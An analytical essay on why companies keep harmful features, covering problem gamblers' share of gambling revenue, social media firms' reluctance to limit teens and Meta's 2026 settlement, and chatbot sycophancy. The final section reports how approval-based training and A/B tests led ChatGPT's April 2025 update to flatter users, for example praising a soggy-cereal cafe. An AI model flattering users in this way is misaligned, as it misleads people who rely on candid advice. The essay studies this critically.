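Researchers have to survey gamblers to find out who has a problem. Many use the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which has nine questions on topics such as betting more than one can afford or returning to win back losses. Scores range from 0 to 27, with 3 to 7 indicating moderate risk and 8 or more indicating problem gambling.

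Wardle, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Is the economic model of gambling dependent on problem gambling?*, surveyed British adults who bet on sports at least monthly. In autumn 2020, the second of the two periods they analyzed, 14.1 percent of 2,980 gamblers scored 3 or more on a measure of problem gambling. That group accounted for 43.5 percent of all the money spent on gambling and more than 80 percent of the money spent at online casinos. However, the group includes people at moderate risk, who may not have been harmed, and most respondents probably reported what they staked, which is much more than they lost.

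A study for the State of Connecticut (2024) looked at a narrower group, the 1.8 percent of residents with gambling problems. Gemini Research surveyed 5,259 adults in the state, along with a separate online panel of 2,847. The firm estimated that this group supplied 51 percent of sports betting revenue, 21.5 percent of all legal gambling revenue and 12.4 percent of lottery revenue, CT Mirror (2024) reported. But 1.8 percent of the main survey is only about 95 people, and not all of them bet on sports, so a few heavy bettors could shift the 51 percent estimate considerably.

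Surveys also depend on gamblers' memory, which is poor. Only about 4 percent of 514 Australian bettors reported their previous month's results to within 10 percent of the figure in their account records. In *Does Pareto Rule Internet Gambling?*, Tom, LaPlante and Shaffer avoided this problem by matching the account records of 1,384 online gamblers with their answers to a short screening test. According to the systematic review *Gambling consumption and harm*, their data suggest that people with gambling problems supplied over 70 percent of online casino revenue. This is the most direct evidence on the question, but the sample is small and the study dates from 2014.

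Other estimates are much lower. Wardle and colleagues cite a calculation by the consultancy Landman Economics that problem gamblers supply 20 percent of British online gambling profits and moderate-risk gamblers another 17 percent. In a Finnish survey covering all forms of gambling, the 2.8 percent of people with a gambling problem accounted for 18.8 percent of spending. The estimated share therefore ranges from about a fifth to more than two thirds and is highest for fast, continuous games such as online casino games. Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission, has asked operators for their own estimates but keeps them confidential.

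High spending and problem gambling overlap only partly. In the Finnish survey, the 4.2 percent of gamblers who spent the most supplied half the money, and 29 percent of them had a gambling problem. NatCen's *Patterns of Play Technical Report 3* (2023) followed up some of the British account holders and found a similar link. Among customers who had lost more than £700 in a year with one operator, 24 percent said they had ever had a gambling problem, compared with 3 percent of those who had lost £100 or less. Only 10.9 percent of the people invited took part, and the survey reached very few of the most extreme spenders.

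### VIP schemes

Operators know which customers bring in the most money, and many have enrolled them in VIP schemes, which may offer a personal account manager, individual bonuses, gifts and invitations to events. The Guardian used a freedom of information request to obtain an internal Gambling Commission report with figures for nine operators. In the most extreme case, VIPs made up 2 percent of an operator's customers and supplied 83 percent of its deposits, according to Racing Post's *Bookmakers could face ban on VIP status for big-spending customers*.

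The Commission also estimated that about 3,760 of 47,000 VIPs, or 8 percent, were probably problem gamblers. An industry commentary, SBC News' *Winning Post online VIP reliance exposed* (2020), noted that this rate came from a small sample of VIPs who had taken a screening test. By the Commission's estimate, VIPs made up only about 2.3 percent of all online problem gamblers, so even a complete ban on VIP schemes would not affect most problem gamblers.

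The strongest evidence on how companies treated these customers comes from the Gambling Commission's casework. Its *High Value Customer and VIP Scheme Monitoring* (2025) describes what investigators repeatedly found before 2020. Some operators accepted weak evidence of where a customer's money came from. VIP teams often worked apart from the staff responsible for safer gambling, and some employees contacted customers who had not asked to hear from them. In several cases, operators used incentives to speed up customers' spending, introduce them to other products, or placate people distressed after heavy losses. A bonus given after heavy losses encourages someone to keep gambling when they might have stopped.

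The Guardian reported that VIP treatment was a factor in seven of every ten regulatory penalties, which SBC News called a fair point. Between 2017 and March 2023, British operators received penalties totaling £188 million, typically for failing to check on customers who were losing large amounts. In the United States, Baltimore sued DraftKings and FanDuel in April 2025, alleging that they used customers' data to identify people with gambling problems and target them with bonuses and personalized offers.

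The account records that identify an operator's valuable customers can also help identify customers who need protection. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* tested whether the records of 1,287 players at a European online casino could predict their answers to the nine-question index. The operator chooses what its staff do with that information.

In October 2020, the Commission tightened its rules on VIP schemes. Operators now have to check that members can afford their gambling and make a named senior executive accountable for the scheme. Before the change, 22 operators in the Commission's sample had a total of 42,349 VIP members. Afterward, 18 operators had 1,711, and in 2023–24 a similar sample had 1,616. VIPs supplied about 3 percent of revenue at the 12 operators that reported it. The Commission identified 44 cases from 2018 and 2019 in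 which VIP treatment had allegedly contributed to a customer's gambling, but only two from 2022 and 2023.

These figures show that the schemes shrank, but a former VIP can keep losing money as an ordinary customer. The Commission acknowledges that it cannot monitor whether members are being harmed. The schemes also grew at four land-based casinos, where VIP revenue rose from £19 million to £52 million in two years.

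Operators' revenue is better evidence that companies gave up money. Forrest and McHale cite Commission data from early 2023 in which the number of customers losing more than £500 a month had fallen by 8 percent. One large operator had cut the share of its income from high spenders from 19 to 5 percent in three years. Operators' revenue had fallen by about 16 percent, although they had more active accounts and took more bets. The Commission attributed the drop to operators withdrawing from customers they considered risky.

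Forrest and McHale suggest that the companies feared both larger fines and new laws requiring strict checks on what customers can afford. The fines alone seem too small to explain the companies' restraint, since British customers lost £6.4 billion online in a single year, about 34 times the total penalties over six years. The threat of new laws was probably more important. Such laws could remove most of the heavy spenders at once, while a company that showed restraint early might be allowed to keep those who could afford their losses.

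Governments and sports that share gambling income also rely on heavy spenders, which gives them their own reasons to hesitate over a fix. British racing receives a levy of about 10 percent of what bookmakers earn from bets on its races, and about 60,000 people supplied more than half of the seven operators' horse racing revenue. Connecticut's government collected about $654 million from gambling in fiscal 2022.

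### Two limits on stakes

Britain has twice imposed a fix on the whole market by limiting how much a person can stake at once. A stake limit slows losses but doesn't cap them. Someone who plays an online slot ten times a minute at £5 a spin stakes £3,000 an hour. In Forrest and McHale's data, operators kept an average of 4.2 percent of stakes across online gaming. At that rate, the player would lose about £126 an hour.

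The first limit applied to fixed-odds betting terminals, machines in betting shops that offered roulette and similar games. On April 1, 2019, the government cut the maximum stake from £100 to £2, and revenue from the machines fell sharply. That July, the bookmaker William Hill announced plans to close about 700 shops because of the change.

The effect on players is less clear. In NatCen's survey, 65 percent of people who had used the machines said they had not changed their gambling, though some of them may never have staked more than £2. Another 13 percent played the machines for shorter periods, 11 percent gambled more on other offline activities, and 10 percent started playing online slots. The survey did not measure harm before and after the cut, so it cannot show whether the people who had been losing the most were better off.

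NatCen also used account records to check whether players had moved online, where no stake limit applied at the time. Among machine users who also played online slots, 47 percent reduced their quarterly slot stakes by at least £25 after the cut, and 10 percent increased them by that much. Only 24 percent of other slot players reduced theirs. Displacement would have produced the opposite result, but this finding rests on 34 machine users followed for three months, and their accounts with other operators could have shown a different pattern.

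The second limit came in 2025. From April, adults aged 25 and over could stake at most £5 a spin on online slots, and from May those aged 18 to 24 could stake at most £2. Some operators had already nearly halved the proportion of players staking more than £50 a spin by early 2023.

Online gambling revenue was only slightly lower than a year earlier, according to AMLP Forum's *Gambling Commission reports that overall gambling activity remains high*, a summary of later operator data. The fall came mainly from betting on real events, while the number of bets and spins reached a record. This could mean that slots players made more spins at lower stakes, but totals cannot show whether the heaviest losers lost less.

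Population surveys don't settle whether harm fell either. SBC News' *GSGB for 2025 revealed* (2026) reports that the share of British adults scoring 8 or more on the severity index fell from 2.7 percent in 2024 to 2.4 percent in 2025, while the share at moderate risk rose from 3.1 to 3.5 percent. These changes are small, and the figures cover every kind of gambling. Respondents also answer about the past 12 months, so many answers in 2025 described play from before the limits. In June 2026, the charity GamCare said that 81.5 percent of people who contacted it and named a type of gambling had a problem with online play (Focus Gaming News, *GamCare flags rise in gambling issues linked to online play*). That was the highest share in five years, but it would also rise if fewer people sought help for offline gambling.

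### The industry's reply

Gambling companies argue that adults should decide for themselves how much to spend. Many heavy gamblers are wealthy or enjoy gambling more than other things, and most of the top spenders in the Finnish survey did not have a gambling problem. Australian research that Forrest and McHale cite found that only 7 to 12 percent of people who exceeded its suggested spending limits experienced harm. A strict limit would restrict everyone who wants to spend more than it allows in order to protect the minority who are harmed.

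This argument is weaker for people who have tried to gamble less and failed. NatCen asked customers whose online gambling had stayed the same or increased since June 2019 whether they had tried to stop or cut down in that time. A quarter had. The share was 36 percent among those who had lost more than £700 in the earlier year and 42 percent among those who had played only gaming products. Wealth does not explain the pattern of losses either. In NatCen's published account data, customers in the most deprived fifth of areas accounted for 25 percent of gaming losses, compared with 15 percent for those in the least deprived fifth.

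Operators also point to voluntary tools such as deposit limits and time-outs, which let people restrict themselves without affecting anyone else. But few people use them, and only 19 percent of NatCen's respondents had ever taken a time-out. *Acceptability and Perceived Usefulness of a Digital Gambling Harm Minimization Tool* attributes low uptake partly to a belief that the tools are only for people with gambling problems. Yet many customers say they would like to use them. Most participants in "Digital Addiction" used the screen-time limits, and gambling tools might attract more users if operators presented them as ordinary budgeting. However, an operator that depends on heavy spenders has little reason to make them popular.

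The industry's most serious objection is that restricted customers will go elsewhere. About 60 percent of NatCen's respondents already gambled with more than one operator, so if only one operator restricts its customers, they may lose their money to a rival instead. A limit that covers all licensed operators solves that part of the problem. Germany's €1,000 monthly deposit limit works this way, whereas Belgium's weekly limit applies to each website separately.

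Unlicensed sites are not bound by any such limit. *GAMSTOP Users and Underage Players Produce Nearly All Revenue for Illegal Gambling* (2025), a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, estimates that they took £583 million from British customers in 2024 and £379 million in the first half of 2025. Those figures imply that their share of the online market rose from about 7 to 9 percent. According to the release, nearly all of this money came from minors and from people who had signed up to GAMSTOP, the national scheme that blocks people from licensed gambling sites. If so, unlicensed sites undermine protection for some of the people who need it most, but the figures do not show that stake limits or VIP rules drove ordinary heavy spenders to them. When the Commission asked 30 operators about the VIP rules, four reported that some customers had moved elsewhere, possibly to illegal sites, but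 they did not blame the rules alone.

### How far AI products resemble gambling apps

Pricing determines whether an AI company can depend on a few users in the same way. If 100,000 people each pay $20 a month for a chatbot, the 2,000 most dependent users supply 2 percent of the revenue, however many hours they spend talking to it. If only those 2,000 switched to a $200 monthly plan, they would supply about 17 percent.

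A flat price limits what each person pays, but dependent users can still supply much of the income if most other people use the product for free. Suppose only 5,000 of the 100,000 users subscribe at $20, and 1,500 of the subscribers are dependent. Those 1,500 are 1.5 percent of all users but bring in 30 percent of the revenue, which the company would lose if a fix caused them to cancel.

In-app purchases and usage charges remove the limit on what one person can spend. A companion chatbot that sells virtual gifts or extra messages could earn hundreds of dollars a month from someone who finds it hard to stop, and its maker would then have the same reason as a gambling company not to fix the harmful behavior. But a business that runs a coding assistant all day can also spend heavily on usage charges. As with wealthy gamblers, relying on such customers discourages a company from fixing harmful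 behavior only if that behavior is part of what they are paying for.

Advertising falls between a flat fee and a usage charge. It earns more from people who stay longer, but a day has only 24 hours, so no one can use a chatbot for more than 24 times as long as someone who uses it for an hour a day. In Forrest and McHale's data, by contrast, gamblers had to stake about 50 times as much to enter the top 1 percent as to enter the top 20 percent.

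## When a company that acts alone loses users: social media

Teenagers often use several social media apps a day, so a company that limits its own app may lose their time to a rival and leave them hardly better off. British bookmakers face a similar difficulty, because a gambler restricted by one bookmaker can place the same bets with another.

### The problem of acting alone

Companies face the *problem of acting alone* when each would accept a fix if its rivals made it too, but would lose users by going first because its rivals would still offer what it had removed.

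Suppose two platforms, A and B, each earn $100 million a year from teenagers and are considering limiting them to two hours a day. If both adopt the limit, teenagers spend some of the freed time asleep or with friends, and each platform earns $92 million. If only A adopts it, many teenagers move to B, so A earns $80 million and B earns $110 million. A platform without a limit expects to lose $15 million a year to lawsuits and bad press. The table shows annual earnings after those losses, in millions of dollars.

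| | B has no limit | B adopts the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A has no limit** | A 85, B 85 | A 95, B 80 |
| **A adopts the limit** | A 80, B 95 | A 92, B 92 |

A and B each earn more without the limit, whatever the other does, so neither adopts it. Each earns $85 million, but would earn $92 million if both had the limit.

The outcome depends on the expected legal and reputational cost. If it is below $8 million, the platforms don't want even a shared limit. Between $8 million and $18 million, both would gain from a shared limit, but neither adopts one. Between $18 million and $20 million, each would follow its rival but not go first, and above $20 million each would act alone. Costly enough lawsuits can therefore produce the limit without coordination, but a law or agreement that binds both platforms can produce it when the expected cost is much lower.

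### Users who would prefer that nobody had the app

Users can face a similar problem. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would want for deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students first answered assuming everyone else would stay. They then put a value on deactivating the accounts of most students at their college, including their own. The economists told them that some of these choices might be carried out, which gave them a reason to answer truthfully.

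Users wanted an average of $59 to quit TikTok while others stayed, and $47 to quit Instagram. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone, themselves included, off TikTok, and $10 to have everyone off Instagram. For the average user, being off TikTok was therefore about $87 worse when others stayed than when everyone left. About six in ten active TikTok users and just under half of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed.

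These users stay on a product they would rather nobody had, so a company that tracks only departures would count them as satisfied. Their problem differs from the self-control problems that "Digital Addiction" measured, because someone with perfect self-control could still fear being left out. A limit on every teenager's use might also be more popular than the same limit on one teenager.

The experiment is limited evidence for such a policy. The participants were college students predicting how they would feel about a mass deactivation. They also put a value on removing one platform completely while others remained, which is a much bigger change than a two-hour cap.

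### Five decisions in the internal documents

Leaks and lawsuits have made some of the companies' internal discussions public. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021) used documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. In January 2018, after a year of declining comments and shares, Facebook began to favor posts likely to provoke comments and reshares. Its researchers later warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage and that false and violent material was especially common among reshared posts.

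Staff proposed that the ranking system stop boosting posts it predicted long chains of users would reshare. Facebook had already done this for civic and health topics, and this had reduced the spread of false content there. In April 2020, staff asked Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to extend the change. According to an employee's account of the meeting, Zuckerberg did not want to apply the change broadly, and the company would not launch it if it significantly reduced interactions between users.

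The second decision was about filters that make a face look as if it has had cosmetic surgery. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, suspended them in 2019. According to the state attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, a design executive proposed a permanent ban, which outside experts and several teams supported. Another executive warned that a broad ban would make the company less competitive in Asian markets, in emails that lawyers presented at a 2026 trial in Los Angeles. In 2020 Zuckerberg decided to allow the filters, citing demand for them and a lack of data showing harm, though Meta would not recommend them to users.

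The clearest estimate of how many users a company would lose by making a fix comes from a proposal to make teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default, so that strangers could not easily contact them. According to plaintiffs' filings that TIME reported on in 2025, Meta's researchers recommended this in 2019, and the company's growth team estimated the next year that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year as a result. Meta made new accounts private by default for users under 16 in 2021 and extended the setting to all teenagers in 2024.

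TikTok judged a screen-time tool for teenagers partly by whether media coverage improved public trust, according to internal documents quoted in Kentucky's lawsuit. The state had failed to redact the documents properly, and NPR reported them in *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* (2024). The tool showed teenagers a prompt after 60 minutes and let them continue by entering a passcode. In a test, it reduced average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, and TikTok released it anyway. A project manager wrote that reducing time spent was not the goal. A TikTok spokesperson said the complaint took quotations out of context.

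Hidden like counts are a more awkward case for the companies' critics. Instagram tested hiding the counts because staff thought seeing them encouraged users to compare themselves with others. According to documents that The Wall Street Journal published, the test did not change overall measures of well-being. Meta let users choose to hide the counts in 2021, partly because executives expected parents and the press to approve. A company gives up little when it offers a popular fix without much measured benefit, especially if most people never turn it on.

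### What the documents can prove about motive

These documents are good evidence that staff raised concerns and that managers considered the potential loss of engagement, but weaker evidence that this loss decided the outcome. Plaintiffs choose the most damaging passages from a vast number of messages, and an employee may be wrong about why someone else made a decision.

Zuckerberg's stated reasons for allowing the filters show why it is hard to infer a company's motive from a single decision. If many people want a filter, a company that cares only about revenue will keep it, and so will one that believes adults should choose for themselves. Better evidence would come from comparing many decisions to see whether Meta usually adopted fixes that didn't reduce engagement and rejected equally promising ones that did. A handful of leaked cases cannot establish that pattern, and there are exceptions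 to it. In early 2018, for example, Zuckerberg told investors that showing fewer viral videos had reduced time on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day.

Motive matters less for predicting what a company will do. If a team may launch a fix only when it does not reduce interactions, effective fixes for overuse will tend to be blocked, however much managers care about users.

Courts also don't always need to establish motive. Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care. The states' consumer-protection claims depended largely on whether Meta's public statements matched what it knew. In an order that FindLaw reproduces, a federal judge allowed many of those claims to proceed, finding that the alleged "yearslong public campaign of deception" fit the states' laws.

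### The verdicts of 2026

Two juries ruled against social media companies in March 2026. On March 24, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and imposed $375 million in penalties, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication. The state had asked for about $2 billion, Reason (2026) reported. In August, a court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to reduce the harm and limited under-18 accounts to 90 hours of use a month, about three hours a day.

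On March 25, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a lawsuit brought by one user and awarded $6 million. Google, which owns YouTube, was responsible for $1.8 million (Fortune, 2026), leaving $4.2 million for Meta. Both sums are trivial for the companies, but thousands of similar claims are pending.

The verdicts are not final. By late August, Meta was appealing the Los Angeles decision and challenging the New Mexico judgments. In November, Bansal (2026) reported in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* that TikTok, YouTube, Meta and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had all settled with two teenage plaintiffs before opening statements in the next test case, avoiding another Los Angeles verdict. The terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot use them to estimate what each remaining claim might cost.

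### Meta's defense

Meta denied the states' allegations and settled without admitting wrongdoing. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) presents the settlement as a continuation of earlier work, particularly Teen Accounts, which since 2024 have given teenagers automatic protections and their parents more control. Meta reported 54 million active Teen Accounts in April 2025, but that figure doesn't measure whether teenagers were better off.

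Meta also disputes that its products cause mental illness. Teenagers use several platforms, so it is hard to attribute an individual's depression to one of them. Jess Nall, a litigator who has defended technology companies, told Fortune that Meta had made this argument since the Los Angeles litigation (Gioino, 2026, *Don’t praise Meta ‘for what the court orders them to do’*). The argument helps Meta in individual cases, but it has less force against the states' claims about deceptive statements.

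In 2023 an independent committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine also found the research inconclusive, since it did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Serious harm to a minority could still leave the average effect near zero, and the committee recognized that particular features might harm some young people.

Even Meta's best-known internal finding is open to dispute. A 2019 slide said that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta responded that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that, for most of the other problems in the survey, more of the girls who had them said Instagram helped than said it hurt. These answers are self-reports, so they cannot establish that Instagram caused either harm or benefit.

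### The settlement with the states

The states' case against Meta went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026. The states sought roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026). Meta had warned that damages could exceed $1.4 trillion, nearly its entire market value. The two sides settled on August 26, during the second week of the trial, and the judge approved the agreement.

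By default, Meta will limit teenagers aged 13 to 17 to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can loosen these limits. Meta will also silence most notifications overnight and during school hours, hide like counts by default, and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It will interrupt teenagers after every 15 minutes of continuous use and when they reach 60 and 90 minutes in a day. Most of the product changes are due by late February 2027.

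Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count toward the two-hour limit. A teenager who has used up the allowance on short clips can still watch videos of that length, although Meta may not suggest it.

To apply the limits, Meta has to work out which users are teenagers. Within a year, any age-checking method it buys from another company must mistake no more than 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds, and 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds, for adults. New users who decline the check will receive teenagers' restrictions after 14 days. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the agreement sets no maximum for adults mistaken for teenagers, and that Meta will have to monitor its users more closely. EFF would prefer tools that teenagers control themselves.

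Under the settlement, infinite scroll still keeps loading posts as a user moves down the page. The timed pauses only interrupt it, although Fortune described the settlement as curbing the feature. Teenagers can choose a chronological feed and turn off autoplay, but the personalized feed and autoplay stay on unless they or their parents change the settings. If families use these options as rarely as gamblers use gambling companies' voluntary tools, the options will have little effect. In preliminary findings in July, the European Commission concluded that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and Meta's recommendation systems breach European law. The law firm Mishcon de Reya contrasts the settlement with the Commission's demand that Meta disable such features by default.

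Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general will jointly choose an independent auditor, paid by Meta, to check compliance. The auditor can examine raw data, internal documents and staff communications, except for legally privileged material, and can report concerns directly to the committee. Reports follow a yearly cycle. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must get the auditor's approval for a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

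The public will see only an executive summary of each final report. Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute said parents would therefore be unlikely to see the data they need to judge the platform's safety for themselves (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The audit mainly checks whether Meta has made the promised changes, and Meta could make all of them without reducing harm. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified for the states, wants someone other than Meta to measure how much harm young people experience.

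### How much Meta will pay

News reports put the settlement total at either $17.1 billion or about $18 billion. PPC Land added up the payment schedules in the signed agreement and found a guaranteed $12.19 billion and a maximum of $17.21 billion, including $459 million for separate privacy claims. Meta puts the total at about $18 billion and describes $12.7 billion of that as guaranteed. The difference is probably due to Texas, which settled separately for more than $1 billion. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) reaches about $18 billion by combining the two deals. Texas also seems to explain why Meta counts 52 attorneys general while the agreement lists 51, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

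The guaranteed installments come to about $1.17 billion a year for ten years. Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, so each installment equals less than two days of that revenue. Meta owes the money however much time teenagers spend on its apps, so the payments don't increase its incentive to make future fixes. The court-enforced limits matter more, because Meta can no longer drop them when they reduce engagement.

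### The payments that depend on rivals

About $5 billion, or 29 percent of the maximum, depends on what Meta's rivals do. If they accept similar terms, Meta's limits also become stricter.

| | Initial terms | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours across both apps | 1 hour per app, 2 hours across both |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of these limits | 5 years | Full 10-year term |
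| Maximum payment | $12.19 billion | $17.21 billion |

*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) says the daily limit would fall to one hour. That limit applies to each app separately, so a teenager who uses both could still spend two hours a day on them.

Accounts also differ on which rivals count. Meta's announcement names only TikTok and YouTube, but the agreement also names Snap, and all three must accept equivalent limits and age checks. They can do so through a settlement, because a law requires it, or voluntarily with an independent auditor's certification. For a state to receive the extra money, rivals with annual profits above $10 billion must also owe it a comparable payment. Snap's profits are far below that threshold, which may be why Meta left it out. A large new platform could also count as a rival, but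 the agreement excludes products whose main function is an AI chatbot, so its terms make no adjustment if teenagers spend less time on Instagram and more time talking to chatbots.

The arrangement addresses the problem of acting alone by giving the states a reason to pursue Meta's rivals. A state that fails to bring them in within ten years forfeits its share of the $5 billion. Joseph McNally, a lawyer quoted by Daily Journal, said Meta wanted to avoid putting itself at a business disadvantage by changing its platforms. In the two-platform example, Meta would be A, paying the states to get B to adopt a limit too.

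The 1998 settlement between American states and tobacco companies reduced the payments of companies that signed if they lost market share to companies that had not signed. This protected a company that acted when its rivals did not. Meta gets no such reduction, and it pays more once its rivals have joined.

Under another clause, if a state in the agreement later gives Meta's rivals Snap, TikTok or YouTube easier terms on time limits, age checks or audits, that state must ease Meta's terms to match. If Meta accepts stricter time limits in another state within two years, the states in the agreement get those limits too.

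In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose particular rules on its competitors. Keller also warns that settlements let governments obtain restrictions that might be unconstitutional as laws, and that affected users have no opportunity to challenge them. Binding every platform may keep companies from losing users to unrestricted competitors, but it also leaves teenagers who use social media without harm no unrestricted platform to choose.

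### How much one company's limit can do

To estimate how much the settlement's effect depends on the other platforms, Lauren Hale of Stony Brook University and colleagues applied its rules to past app-use data from a large American study of adolescents. Spangler (2026), in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*, reports that Instagram and Facebook accounted for only 19.7 percent of the teenagers' time on five major platforms. The two-hour limit would have affected 7.7 percent of participants if it covered only Meta's apps, but 63.1 percent if it covered all five platforms. On nights when the midnight block applied, it would have prevented 10 minutes of use on Meta's apps, compared with 37 minutes across all five platforms.

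Hale described the estimates as an outer limit. They don't account for teenagers who would move to another app or get around the age checks. The 63.1 percent figure also seems to be based on all five platforms sharing a single two-hour allowance, which the settlement would not create. Even if every rival adopted a one-hour limit, a teenager could spend two hours on Meta's apps and another hour each on TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, or five hours a day in total.

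### How rivals have responded

TikTok and YouTube did not answer Fortune's questions about Meta's appeal for them to join it. A month later, TikTok settled a lawsuit by Alabama just before trial. Teenagers in that state will get a two-hour daily limit, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and pauses at the same intervals as on Meta's apps, according to ABC News' *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (2026). TikTok said the agreement built on its commitment to protecting teenagers.

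Keller considers TikTok's product commitments weak compared with Meta's, even though some of the wording is identical. Alabama also joined the Meta settlement, so if TikTok's terms are considered less strict, the state may have to relax Meta's. Alabama receives $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok. Like Meta, TikTok has given a state a financial interest in what happens elsewhere, but the extra money depends on settlements with TikTok itself, so it does nothing to bind YouTube or Snap.

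Snap and YouTube settled the Los Angeles cases, but confidential settlements with individual plaintiffs do not meet the conditions in Meta's agreement. The stricter limits had not taken effect when Hale and colleagues published their estimates on November 25. The states can still sue, and Pennsylvania's attorney general has said they will keep pressing other companies to change. Each rival's choice depends on whether it expects those suits to cost more than losing teenage users would.

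## When users prefer the harmful behavior: flattering chatbots

Social media companies resist limits on use partly because teenagers could move to a rival. A chatbot company that wants to remove flattery has a further difficulty because many people like flattery and the company trains its models on their approval. A chatbot can therefore become more flattering without anyone at the company choosing that.

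### From approval to behavior

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she plans to use her savings to open a candle shop, and asks what it thinks. The chatbot could point out that her plan leaves out rent and suggest selling at a market for a few months first. Or it could call the plan brave and say her passion will set the shop apart. The candid answer is more useful, but the flattering one can score higher at every stage of training and testing.

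The company first collects ratings by showing both answers to 100 people with similar plans, and 60 of them choose the praise. They decide within seconds, but the missing rent would hurt them months later.

The company then uses these choices to train a *reward model*, which predicts people's preferences. A common method sets the difference between two answers' scores equal to the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first to the second. Here people prefer the praise by 60 to 40, so it scores ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher. The reward model also scores answers in conversations nobody has rated, so it may favor praise when someone asks about a poem or a quarrel.

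Next, the company trains the chatbot to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. If the chatbot can give only these two answers, full training multiplies the odds of the flattering one by 1.5^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. A chatbot that flattered people 20 percent of the time before this training would do so 94 percent of the time afterward if β were 0.1, and 36 percent if β were 0.5. With a weak penalty, a modest majority of raters can produce a chatbot that flatters almost everyone, including the 40 percent who preferred candor.

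Suppose a company runs an A/B test in which 52 percent of people using a flattering version of its chatbot return the next day, compared with 50 percent of people using the other version. If the company gives enough weight to return visits, it will release the flattering version.

Real training has more safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Which answer scores higher depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose a quality signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while an approval signal gives the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. The candid answer scores higher overall as long as approval gets less than 40 percent of the weight.

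Before a release, OpenAI also ran the model on prepared test questions, had experts talk with it, and checked its safety. In early 2025, the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so a model that was too nice to ordinary users could pass them.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI has published two accounts of how an update made ChatGPT too flattering. The New York Times published a third in November 2025, after interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

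In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told a newspaper that this was controversial because the company had previously judged its work by whether it impressed people as research. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

User preferences had also become an important part of training. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in a blog post by ziyunli, reported that ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and that staff called training on these choices "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, had relied heavily on such choices but improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept using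 the method, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

For the April update, OpenAI changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In the candle shop example, this is like raising approval's share of the score above 40 percent. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the update, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

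Engineers made many versions of the update and tested the most promising ones on users. Four employees told The New York Times that users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH did worse in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which staff talk with a model to see how it feels to use. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users too much. Three employees said the team set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's milder account is that some testers felt the model was "slightly off" but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal review. In either case, managers had to weigh favorable numbers against a few people's impressions.

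OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its own guidelines discouraged the behavior and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI released the ChatGPT update HH because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached all users the next day. Users immediately complained about its absurd praise. When one of them jokingly proposed a cafe serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

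This problem was unusually easy to fix. The flattery was obvious, people complained about it publicly, and users had had HH for only a few days, so few could have come to depend on it. OpenAI also had a recent version ready to restore.

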